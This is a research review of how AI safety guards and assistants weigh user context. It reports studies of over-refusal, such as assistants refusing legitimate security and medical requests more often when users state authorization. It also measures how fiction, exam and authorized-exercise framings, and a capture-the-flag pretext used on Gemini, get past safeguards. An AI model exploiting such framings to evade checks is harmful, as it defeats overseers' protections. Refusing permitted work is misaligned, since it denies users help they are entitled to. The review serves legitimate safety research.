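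The average system refused 18.4% of the requests with harmless profiles, almost the same share as for the risky ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5.8% of the risky requests and 5.6% of the harmless ones, and the two older versions flagged the harmless ones more often. This comparison is rough because the two sets differ in size and perhaps in their mix of topics, but it gives no sign that the guards used the profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did use it, refusing 63.8% of the risky requests and 30.5% of the harmless ones.

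Some of the labels are debatable. It isn't obvious, for example, that an assistant should refuse to help someone with depression buy cocktail ingredients. But debatable labels can't explain why the guards' verdicts barely differed between the two kinds of profile.

Some of the assistants improved when In and colleagues had them first write down what they should avoid telling the particular user, and then answer with those notes in view. Across the 15 assistants, the average refusal rate on risky requests rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while the share of harmless requests they answered fell only from 79.8% to 77.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, and it also answered more of the harmless requests. Four of the other assistants got worse. At least the models that improved seem to have been failing to apply information they already had. The researchers did not try the method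 on the guards.

### Training outweighs context and policy

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges, with separate tests of whether they respond to new information and to a new policy. Ten of the 13 judges were general-purpose models. The other three were dedicated guards: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard.

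Write $f(x \mid s)$ for a judge's verdict on a request $x$ under a policy $s$. Context-sensitivity is the share of $N$ requests on which the verdict changes when the judge also receives some context $c$:

$$\text{Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \oplus c_i \mid s) \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Here $\oplus$ means that the context is added to the request, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the verdict changes and 0 otherwise. Steerability is the share of verdicts that change when a policy $s'$ replaces $s$:

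$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Both measures count changes in the verdict in either direction, whether or not the new verdict is correct, so Alloula and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human labels.

The context in these experiments was a human annotator's short explanation of a slang term or an event, and it contained no information about the user. One dataset, NovelPrompts, has 194 English requests that refer to things that appeared after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends. People can't tell whether these requests are safe without knowing the reference. With the explanation, the judges' F1 rose by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while Alibaba's Qwen3 did slightly worse. In the other dataset, which has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and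 Korean, explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the local terms.

Alloula and colleagues propose that context mostly matters when a judge does not already lean strongly toward a verdict. In support, they found that judges changed their verdicts more often on requests containing words that are rare in web text. If they are right, the nurse's stated profession is unlikely to change the verdict on the question about painkillers, because every word in it is familiar and a judge has probably learned a strong association between dangerous doses and self-harm. This is an extrapolation, since the study did not test claims about profession.

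The policy experiments are closer to the nurse's problem, because an operator who wants to serve nurses would normally write an exemption into the policy. The standard policy allowed neutral information on sensitive topics. One variant allowed any mention of self-harm and banned all sexual content, and another banned even neutral information on every sensitive topic. According to the human labels, the variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed about 5%. The 15% figure is approximate, because a judge that wrongly blocked something under the standard policy might not need to change its verdict under a stricter one. But the judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, so the written policy seems to have contributed little.

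The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with safety as they had learned it. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them labeled over 95% of a set of sports texts correctly, although Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did notably worse. Disguising the task also helped. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the variants when the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 but kept the definitions the same.

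More changes did not always improve accuracy. The disguise raised accuracy on the multilingual requests from 57.5% to 68.1% under the variant that permitted mentions of self-harm. But accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4% under the variant that banned neutral information, when the judges also assessed an assistant's responses.

A guard may therefore keep blocking clinicians even after an operator exempts them in the policy, and ordinary benchmarks won't reveal the problem. Alloula and colleagues found no reliable relation between a judge's accuracy, its sensitivity to context and its steerability. However, their prompts asked for only a label, without an explanation. In the NVIDIA experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues, written reasoning helped most with unusual policies, so a reasoning guard might do better.

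### Why harmless text changed verdicts in one study and not the other

Alloula and colleagues also shuffled the explanations, so that each request came with one written for a different request. This irrelevant context had almost no effect on F1. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite. It studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents related to a user's question and adds them to it. The researchers attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and gave the combined text to three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models set up as guards.

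The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. On average, 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests that the guards passed rose by about 7 percentage points. The passages also changed 8.4% of the verdicts on an assistant's responses. A single passage produced much of the effect. Random passages also changed verdicts, though less often for three of the five guards when they screened requests.

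The two results are probably compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things. F1 can stay the same while individual verdicts change if corrections and new errors roughly balance. On the multilingual requests, Alloula and colleagues report that judges kept over 70% of their verdicts when given context, which is consistent with as many changes as She and colleagues found.

All the requests in She and colleagues' main set were also harmful, whereas most of Alloula and colleagues' were safe. In She and colleagues' second test, of 1,569 harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, about 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. So the Wikipedia passages seem to have pushed the guards toward "safe" regardless of the request. That fixes false positives but creates false negatives, and the two partly cancel out in a mixed dataset.

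The studies also differed in the text they added. Alloula et al. placed a short explanation after the conversation. She et al. merged at least 5,000 characters of encyclopedia text into the request itself, where a guard could more easily treat it as part of what it had to judge. Dedicated guards also made up a larger part of the sample in She et al. Llama Guard 4, which both studies tested, had the highest rate of changed verdicts on harmful requests in that sample.

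A nurse who adds a page of clinical background to a question might therefore get it past a guard more often. But the benefit would come from the page's harmless tone, and an attacker can paste in the same page. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases. For four of the five guards, though, it increased the share of mistakes among the remaining changes on harmful requests.

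### When saying "I'm authorized" goes with more refusals

Computer security is a natural area for testing how models treat true claims, since defenders have to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, three assistants from 2024, with no separate guard. The assistants refused 12.2% of requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

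Prompts that stated or hinted at authorization, for example by naming the competition or the user's defensive team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest.

| Prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No authorization signal | 11.6% |
| Authorization signal | 21.8% |
| The same tasks after a rewrite without the signal | 13.7% |
| Offensive terms, no authorization signal | 28.7% |
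| Offensive terms and an authorization signal | 50.0% |

Prompts that contained offensive terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", had a refusal rate of 30.5%, compared with 11.2% for those that didn't.

Campbell and colleagues call the higher refusal rate for authorized users a paradox, and suggest that models either treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive or recognize it as a common trick. The evidence for the higher refusal rate is weaker than the headline numbers make it appear.

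The most dramatic figure is the least certain because it comes from a small sample. The published percentages imply that only about 10 prompts contained both an offensive term and an authorization signal, and that the models refused about 5 of them. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 10 is roughly 19% to 81%, which includes the 28.7% refusal rate for prompts without the signal.

The labels came from keyword lists. The list for authorization includes explicit statements, but also phrases like "our network" and the word "defender", which is part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus software, so some prompts in the authorized group may not have claimed any authorization. The rules for detecting refusals matched phrases such as warnings about possible misuse, which can appear in a helpful answer. If authorized users mostly received more warnings, these rules would have recorded more refusals.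 When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the rules counted 50%. That sample can't have been typical, since the same rules found refusals in only 12.2% of the full dataset.

Confounding is also a problem. People tend to explain themselves when they know a request looks bad, so the prompts that mention authorization may have been more alarming to begin with. To address this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the authorization signals and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. Assistants can answer differently from one attempt to the next, so some of those prompts would probably succeed on a second try without rewording. Resending the original prompts would have shown how many. The one rewrite they print in full also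 changes the wording about who would benefit from the requested tool.

Authorization signals explain only a small part of why these assistants refused. In the same study, a classifier that used only the presence of offensive terms and an authorization signal predicted refusals barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.572. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A classifier that used a numerical representation of the prompt's full meaning reached 0.827.

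The blog post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a small, informal experiment that made a cleaner comparison by running the same 100 items three times with and without a stated research purpose. The task was to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. Stating the purpose increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave partial or degraded answers without refusing. A true statement of purpose can therefore backfire with some assistants, though all four models are now old.

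### Could the suspicion be rational?

The Bayesian argument implies that a claim should count against a user if malicious users make it more often than honest ones. A higher refusal rate for people who mention authorization could then be sensible rather than paradoxical.

Campbell and colleagues' data offer a rough estimate of how often honest defenders mention their authorization. Judging from their percentages, about 6% of the prompts carried an authorization signal, even though every user was authorized. If that holds elsewhere, the claim would be grounds for suspicion if more than about 6% of malicious users made it, which seems plausible. If a quarter of them did, the claim would multiply the odds that a user is malicious by about four. Students typing in a hurry during a competition may explain themselves less than professionals do, so the true threshold could be higher.

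The dataset contains no malicious requests, so we can't tell from it whether the assistants' suspicion would have stopped any attackers. Without knowing that, we can't judge whether 21.8% is too high.

There is still good reason to doubt that the assistants weighed the evidence well. They refused most often on system hardening (configuring a computer so that it is harder to attack), at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%. A sensible guard considers the possible harm, so it should be most lenient about hardening, where answers usually help an attacker much less than answers about exploits do. Rational suspicion might explain why an authorization claim raises refusals, but it can't easily explain this pattern.

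If guards penalize the claim, honest users who notice will also stop explaining themselves, and the guard will lose information that could have distinguished them from attackers. Campbell and colleagues worry especially about autonomous security agents, whose instructions often state that they are authorized to analyze threats. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may just fail at the task. However, their experiment did not test authorization stated by an operator.

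### Better judgment or more distrust?

A system can stop more harmful requests by getting better at recognizing them or by becoming more reluctant to allow any request. Honest users benefit from better recognition, but general reluctance blocks more of their legitimate requests. A test that contains only harmful cases can't show which change occurred.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to both false and legitimate notices. Five models with simulated tools received notices with requests such as making a payment, handing over login details or changing a schedule. Each of the 196 false notices was paired with a legitimate one from the same fictional organization. In one condition, the model first got a short warning about misinformation. The models acted as agents rather than guards, and the user was honest even when the notice was false, so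 the results apply to guards only by analogy.

| Model | Harmful actions, without → with warning | Legitimate actions, without → with warning | Gap between the two, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 60 → 41 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 27 → 40 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 21 → 25 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 16 → 18 points |
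| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 1 → 3 points |

The warning cut Gemini's harmful actions to about a quarter of their previous number, but it also stopped Gemini from completing nearly half of the legitimate tasks it would otherwise have done. The gap between its rates of legitimate and harmful action shrank, so Gemini became less selective. If false and genuine notices were equally common, the warning would be worthwhile only if a harmful action were at least about 1.9 times as bad as a completed task was good. For Gemma 2 27B, the same warning reduced harmful actions by almost as many percentage points with a much smaller loss of legitimate tasks, and the gap widened.

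Each model rated how credible a notice was before acting, but the ratings did not reliably predict the models' actions. Without a warning, the models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Warnings made the ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones in all five models, including Gemini. Harmful actions rose by 15 points on average when Kanaan and colleagues did not ask for the rating. A guard could similarly write a sound analysis of a user's claim and then reach a verdict that doesn't follow from it, so its verdicts need to be tested separately.

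A separate experiment on news-style texts shows that general distrust can easily be mistaken for better judgment. Several kinds of added message, including one unrelated to misinformation, made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to call a text credible, but none changed its ability to distinguish generated texts from genuine ones by more than a trivial amount.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on matched examples of false and genuine notices made it more selective. On real-world scams and false claims, it took 27% of the harmful actions, compared with 97% for a version trained only on genuine notices. It took 96.6% of the legitimate actions, compared with 99.5% for the other version. The improvement depended heavily on asking the model for a credibility rating first. Without that question, the trained model took 71% of the harmful actions, and the results varied a lot between training runs.

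Current assistants differ in the same way. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests them on biology prompts but does not test context claims. It scores them by Youden's $J$, the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. *RefusalBench* reports that refusal rates across 19 models in May 2026 ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Grok 4.20 had the best $J$, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, but on the leaderboard it also refused 91% of the harmless ones, for a $J$ of 0.09.

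Some of those refusals may not have come from the assistants. Nearly all of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which *RefusalBench* takes as a sign that they came from the service around the model and not from the model's reasoning. A biologist who gets such a refusal can't tell whether the assistant considered and rejected the explanation or a guard blocked the request first.

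## Which false contexts change a decision, and by how much?

Systems that give little weight to honest users' context may still change their decisions when dishonest users supply a false one. To test this, researchers have to add a false context to a request without changing the request itself. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) points out that earlier studies of framing usually paraphrased the whole instruction, so the task could change along with its presentation.

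In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five open-weight models complied with 84.4% of requests that presented worker surveillance as workplace management and with none of the requests about exploiting migrants. The paper attributes the difference mainly to technical framing. But the two sets ask for different things, so a model could reasonably refuse one more often than the other regardless of framing.

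Better-controlled studies exist for academic and fictional framing. There is much less evidence on professional credentials, and apparently none on harm reduction.

### Exam questions and a doctor's advice

*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* tests a small medical assistant, not a guard. Google's documentation prohibits the model from naming exact doses, giving definite diagnoses, prescribing treatments, saying whether two drugs are safe together, and telling anyone to skip emergency care. The audit has 50 questions on each topic. MedGemma answered six versions of each question three times, giving 4,500 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer contained prohibited content.

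MedGemma complied with 29.0% of the bare questions. Presenting the question as part of a medical exam raised compliance to 53.1%. Having the user report a doctor's advice raised it to 43.7%, and repeating the question raised it to 37.3%. Two kinds of blunt command to answer produced rates of 32.7% and 32.1%, which were not distinguishable from the baseline in the audit.

In the clinician framing, the user claims no credentials but reports unsafe advice that a doctor supposedly gave and asks whether the model agrees. This tests how readily the model defers to an absent authority, and it also gives the model a wrong answer to endorse.

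To check for chance, the audit used McNemar's test, which compares each question with itself. It took the majority result of the three attempts at each version and then set aside the questions whose result was the same with and without the framing. If the framing had no effect, the rest should change in either direction about equally often. With $b$ questions changing to compliance and $c$ changing away from it, the test statistic is

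$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Under the exam framing, 69 of the 250 questions changed to compliance and 2 changed away from it. The test statistic is about 63, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Because the same questions appear on both sides of the comparison, a few unusually easy ones can't produce the effect.

The averages conceal very different results by topic:

| Topic | Bare question | Exam | Doctor's advice |
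|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 87.3% | 91.3% | 50.7% |
| Diagnosis | 32.9% | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| Dosage | 17.3% | 71.3% | 36.0% |
| Treatment | 5.3% | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| Skipping emergency care | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.3% |

The exam framing worked best on diagnosis and dosage, which are typical exam material, and had no effect on questions about staying home in an emergency. Reported advice from a doctor was the only framing that weakened the emergency rule, but it reduced compliance on drug interactions. The audit suggests that this drop occurred because asking the model whether it agrees encourages it to disagree. Scoring may also have contributed. On a bare question, a correct warning against combining two drugs counted as compliance, because Google doesn't want the model to rule on the matter. For the doctor framing, the judge's instructions focused on whether the model endorsed the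 doctor's advice, so the same warning could easily have counted as non-compliance.

The audit also had two other automated judges score the answers, and all three agreed on only 36.1% of them. The exam framing is the only one that raised compliance under every judge. A judge that matches text patterns measured 7.5% compliance under the clinician framing, below the 12.9% baseline, and 20.9% under one of the blunt commands. The findings on the clinician framing and the blunt commands therefore depend on which judge is used.

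### Other stated purposes

*Beyond Simulations* measures how often assistants give harmful answers. Its prompts include some about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, with and without a claim that the material is for a presentation. With the claim, GPT-5.1 gave more harmful answers in all three areas, and the largest increase was for eating disorders, from 58% to 83%. GPT-5's rate rose from 18% to 34% on eating disorders and from 31% to 45% on substance use, but barely changed on self-harm.

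GPT-5.2 gave slightly fewer harmful answers with the false claim of purpose than without it. This offers limited reassurance, because the model answered 54% of the eating-disorder prompts harmfully without the claim, which left less room for a false purpose to raise the rate.

Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, asked eight assistants for help with research misconduct, such as leaving out facts that readers need, and changed one feature of the request at a time. When the stated aim was to improve the document instead of to mislead people, refusals fell only from 44.2% to 41%. This comparison covers just 13 prompts, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8.

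Stating the user's personal motive raised refusals from 55% to 63% across 39 prompts, and the interval for the increase excludes zero. An increase makes sense because a motive such as a personal stake in the result explains a request without justifying it. The sample may lean toward milder cases, though, because Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the new versions and refused to write 40 of the 200.

### Does refusal follow the frame or the content?

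Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four assistants for fallacious replies to 80 claims, such as a personal attack or a change of subject. The claims range from sports results to disputed political proposals. Each assistant received them in several frames, for a total of 23,990 valid answers. Two of the assistants, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, hardly ever refused in any frame. The refusal rates of the other two changed dramatically:

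| Frame | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Coaching students in debate | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Free choice among three fallacies, no stated purpose | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |

Changing the claim had much less effect. Averaged over models and frames, the refusal rate for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. Kanke concludes that refusal depends mainly on the structure of the request and very little on its content.

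The frame clearly has a large effect here, but "content" means only the topic of the claim. A fallacious reply about a football match is about as dangerous as one about an electoral reform, so a model that refused strictly according to harm would also treat the 80 claims alike. The study doesn't show that a coaching frame would get a model to comply with requests that differ greatly in danger.

It also does not isolate the effect of the stated purpose, because offering a choice of fallacies removed nearly all refusals without any claim about students. Most of the refusals to the plain request concerned personal attacks on a named, fictional opponent, and either frame was enough to remove them.

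The coaching frame also changed what the models wrote. Between 89.2% and 99.1% of the answers named the fallacy they contained, as a teaching example would. The frame is still useful to a propagandist, who can delete that label, but the models were partly adapting their answers to the stated purpose, as a real debate coach would want.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studies whether AI agents accept a request before they start searching for information, and varies the parts of the request separately. Changing what the user wanted the agent to do moved acceptance by 19.1 points, compared with 7.8 points for changing the harmful topic. When the goal became protective or educational and the topic stayed the same, six of seven open-weight models accepted at least 99.7% of the requests. However, the new goal came with a new task, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in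 content. A false context is harder to handle because only the explanation changes and the task stays the same.

### Fiction against authority on harmful requests

The framings above come from different studies with different requests, so their effects are hard to rank. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. It takes 100 harmful requests that were refused when asked plainly and presents each one in nine published kinds of framing to two small assistants, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

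According to the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fictional framing got harmful information from Qwen on 26 of the 100 requests and from Gemma on 15. An appeal to authority worked on 8 requests with Qwen and 1 with Gemma. A third kind of rewording, which makes no claim about purpose or identity, worked more often than either, on 45 requests with Qwen and 63 with Gemma.

Fiction therefore did better than authority on both assistants, although the numbers are small. Some of the authority effect could be chance, because the assistants refused the plain requests with randomness turned off and answered the framed ones with it turned on. Turning randomness on moved refusal of plain requests by 2 points for Gemma and 5 points for Qwen on a subset of the requests. That could explain much of a result of 8 or 1, but not one of 26 or 15.

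The reference judge probably undercounts compliance. On a sample weighted to match all nine framings, human readers put compliance at 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, compared with the judge's 16.5% and 14.9%.

### Professional credentials and harm reduction

Claiming a profession can instead make a model refuse more often. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight assistants harmless prompts on legal subjects, with and without a claim to be a lawyer or a court's legal counsel. The claim raised refusal rates by a factor of 2 to 20. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that this effect was much weaker in German than in French. The claim means the same thing in both languages, so the models probably weren't using it as evidence about the user.

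*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 50 harmless questions about safety, such as which household chemicals are dangerous together. Claiming to be a physician or a researcher made the models neither more nor less cautious, and it did not reduce the share of answers with a safety warning.

Both studies used harmless questions, so neither measures how often a false credential gets a model to give a harmful answer. Bin Safi's authority framing comes closest to testing this. No one seems to have published a test that adds only a false professional credential to harmful requests and gives them to a named guard model.

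No one appears to have measured how false harm-reduction claims affect moderation decisions. *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* grades answers to 12 honest questions, mostly about filters for injecting drugs. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of AI in addiction care, reports no known studies that evaluate language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools. The substance-use prompts in *Beyond Simulations* use a presentation as the excuse for asking, rather than harm reduction.

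Results for the other framings don't show whether a harm-reduction claim makes refusal more or less likely. Kanke's results suggest that some assistants refuse more when a user discloses something that sounds bad, as a harm-reduction claim does. But the claim also presents answering as a form of care, and a medical assistant might respond to that as MedGemma did to the exam.

A test of the effect would have to use requests for details that no one trying to reduce harm would need. Otherwise, it would count good answers as failures.

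### Models that only judge

In several tests, framing affected guards and judges no less than it affected assistants, even though a guard or judge only has to label what it receives. An assistant can also refuse because it is unsure of its own answer or because of how it learned to talk to users.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 100 answers from an assistant, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story while keeping its meaning. People who labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time.

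WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 are guard models, and the fourth judge is the classifier that the HarmBench benchmark uses to score attacks. When the 50 harmful answers were in storytelling style, the HarmBench classifier missed 18, up from 6. ShieldGemma missed 35, up from 25, and WildGuard missed 6, up from 1. Llama Guard 3 missed 1, down from 2. Bullet lists hardly changed the number of misses.

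The three judges that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on safe ones, so part of the effect is a general lean toward answering "safe". But the HarmBench classifier also became worse at telling harmful answers from safe ones, since it made 12 more misses and only 4 fewer false alarms.

These were changes to the style of answers, and no user claimed to be writing fiction. They matter for fictional framing because an assistant that accepts the framing will often answer with a story, so the framing can influence both the assistant and the guard that reads its answer.

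Bin Safi's study shows how large the second effect can be. Seven general-purpose models besides the reference judge sorted the answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Under fictional framing, there were two sets of compliant answers, one of 26 and one of 15. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognized none in either set. Larger models were not reliably better: Llama 3.3 70B recognized 2 and 0, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b recognized 26 and 11.

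Across all nine kinds of framing combined, the small graders labeled most of the compliant answers "evasion". The instructions define that category partly as deflecting into fiction or role-play without harmful details. Bin Safi suggests that the small models responded to the word "fiction" and overlooked the details, despite instructions to judge substance over form. A simple safe-or-unsafe label might have caused fewer mistakes, but the study did not test one.

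Overall agreement can hide this failure. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of Gemma's 900 answers because most were clear refusals, but it never used the label "compliance". With Llama as the judge, fictional framing would have appeared never to work on Gemma. The one dedicated guard that Bin Safi added, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, did much better, recognizing 98 of 101 compliant answers to a further set of requests.

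*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of named guards. The researchers took 300 harmful answers from public records of attacks on assistants and placed a false context before each, leaving the answer unchanged. The context combined a university course with an authorized training exercise. Llama Guard 4 changed 34 of its 277 correct "unsafe" verdicts (12.3%) to "safe", and nearly all of those errors recurred when the researchers repeated the test. A general disclaimer about educational purposes changed only 2.2%, so the larger effect seems to come from naming an institution and an authorization.

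The same false context changed only 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, less than the 1.5% of answers on which the guard gave inconsistent verdicts when it judged the identical text again. So a guard can resist this framing, at least when its input includes the harmful answer.

The comparison between the two guards isn't quite even, because Zhou and colleagues gave only gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy to judge content over tone and not be misled by educational disclaimers. Llama Guard 4 ran in its standard format. In the same study, stricter instructions reduced GPT-4o-mini's error rate under a different framing from 19.9% to 1.7%. The policy may therefore explain some of the difference between the guards, and so may gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning before its verdict.

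The evidence on guards that screen requests is weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 47 requests with a research framing and 28 with a corporate one. On average, the guards missed 73.8% of the harmful requests with the research framing and 87.3% of those with the corporate framing, compared with 8% to 24% across the categories of a public benchmark.

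Young did not test the same requests without the framing, so these figures combine the effect of the framing with the difficulty of the requests. Some of the "misses" may also have been correct. One of Young's printed examples asks which security measures protect against social engineering, which a guard should arguably allow. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces another guard and lists harmful requests inside elaborate fiction among that guard's errors, but gives no rate. There still seems to be no controlled measurement of how false purpose claims affect the way named guards classify requests.

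### Comparing the effects

Percentage points are a poor way to compare systems with different baselines. With a false presentation claim, GPT-5.1's rate of harmful answers on self-harm rose from 44% to 54%. The rate for Ash, a mental health assistant in the same study, rose from 0.4% to 10%. Both rates rose by about 10 points, but Ash's became 25 times as high and GPT-5.1's about 1.2 times as high. However, a large multiple can simply mean that the system was strict to begin with.

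A more useful question is how many of the original blocks disappeared. If a system allows a share $a$ of bare requests and a share $b$ of the same requests with a false context, the net share of blocks removed is

$$r = \frac{b-a}{1-a}$$

For self-harm, this figure is 18% for GPT-5.1 and 10% for Ash. It is net because a framing can also cause a few new blocks. In the table below, the percentages for assistants are the share of requests answered (for the presentation claim, answered harmfully), and those for guards and judges are the share of harmful answers labeled safe.

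| Framing | System | Without → with | Net share of blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | MedGemma-4B, assistant | 29.0% → 53.1% | 34% |
| Reported doctor's advice | MedGemma-4B, assistant | 29.0% → 43.7% | 21% |
| Debate coaching | Claude Opus 4.7, assistant | 62.4% → 99.4% | 98% |
| Presentation, eating disorders | GPT-5.1, assistant | 58% → 83% | 60% |
| Presentation, eating disorders | GPT-5.2, assistant | 54% → 52% | None |
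| Better document | Eight assistants | 55.8% → 59% | 7% |
| Fiction | Qwen2.5-7B, assistant | 0% → 26% | 26% |
| Fiction | Gemma 3 12B, assistant | 0% → 15% | 15% |
| Authority | Qwen2.5-7B, assistant | 0% → 8% | 8% |
| Authority | Gemma 3 12B, assistant | 0% → 1% | 1% |
| Course and authorized exercise | Llama Guard 4, guard | 0% → 12.3% | 12% |
| Course and authorized exercise | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, guard | 0% → 0.3% | 0.3% |
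| Storytelling style | HarmBench classifier, judge | 12% → 36% | 27% |
| Storytelling style | ShieldGemma, guard | 50% → 70% | 40% |
| Storytelling style | WildGuard, guard | 2% → 12% | 10% |
| Harm reduction | No known test | | |

The rows that start from 0% include only requests or answers that the system had handled correctly before the framing.

Stating an academic purpose removed anywhere from none to nearly all of the blocks, so the kind of framing alone predicts very little. How well the framing fits the topic appears to matter, as it did for MedGemma's exam questions. The course context that misled Llama Guard 4 changed about a third of its verdicts on privacy violations and disinformation, but none on malware. Zhou and colleagues note that a sentence of framing blends in better with prose than with code. Differences in training presumably explain why the same words can work on one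 model and fail on another, but none of these studies tested that directly.

The baseline also limits what a test can detect. MedGemma blocked only 12.7% of drug-interaction questions without the exam framing. The framing raised compliance by 4 points, which is about a third of those blocks but small enough to be due to chance. With so few blocks, the result is weak evidence of either resistance or susceptibility to the framing.

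Many of the requests are dual-use, so even the last column does not generally measure how often false claims change decisions. Real students have exam questions too, so MedGemma's 34% measures how strongly the model responds to the claim, whether true or false. A changed decision is an error only if the claim is false and the answer does harm. The same is true of debate coaching, since real debate coaches need examples of bad arguments.

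A rise in compliance measures the false-claim flip rate only when the requests would be harmful in every plausible context, because then no true claim could have justified the answer. For assistants, Bin Safi's requests come closest to meeting this condition. They were drawn from collections of openly malicious requests, and the assistants had refused them without the framing. For guards, the best available figure is 12.3%, for Llama Guard 4. The text it judged already contained the harmful content, and human reviewers checked a sample of the verdicts that changed from "unsafe" to "safe" and agreed that every change in the sample was a mistake.

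## Have real attackers used false context?

Hackers, some working for governments, have lied to AI assistants about who they were and why they wanted help, and in at least two cases the assistant then helped them. The evidence comes from Google and Anthropic and concerns their assistants, Gemini and Claude, and the safety systems around them. The companies rarely say whether a separate guard model screened the messages.

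### Pretexts used on Gemini

The clearest example is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). An actor linked to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on an already compromised system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The actor then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition for practicing hacking skills, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. After that, the actor used the same pretext in many requests about phishing, breaking into particular software, and web shells (small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server).

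This looks like a false-claim flip observed outside the laboratory. Google doesn't publish the two requests in full, though, and the second may have left out details that made the first one alarming, so the false claim may not fully explain the different result. Either way, the actor seems to have kept using the approach after one success, which fits the assumption in the worked example with the hospital claim that attackers adopt whatever gets them an answer.

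Google notes that the same questions would be harmless if a real competitor asked them. The student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' data, for example, were writing during a similar event. Google has since strengthened both its classifiers and Gemini to refuse this kind of help. Google doesn't report how the changes affected real competitors, so Gemini may have become better at recognizing attackers or just stricter with anyone who mentions a competition.

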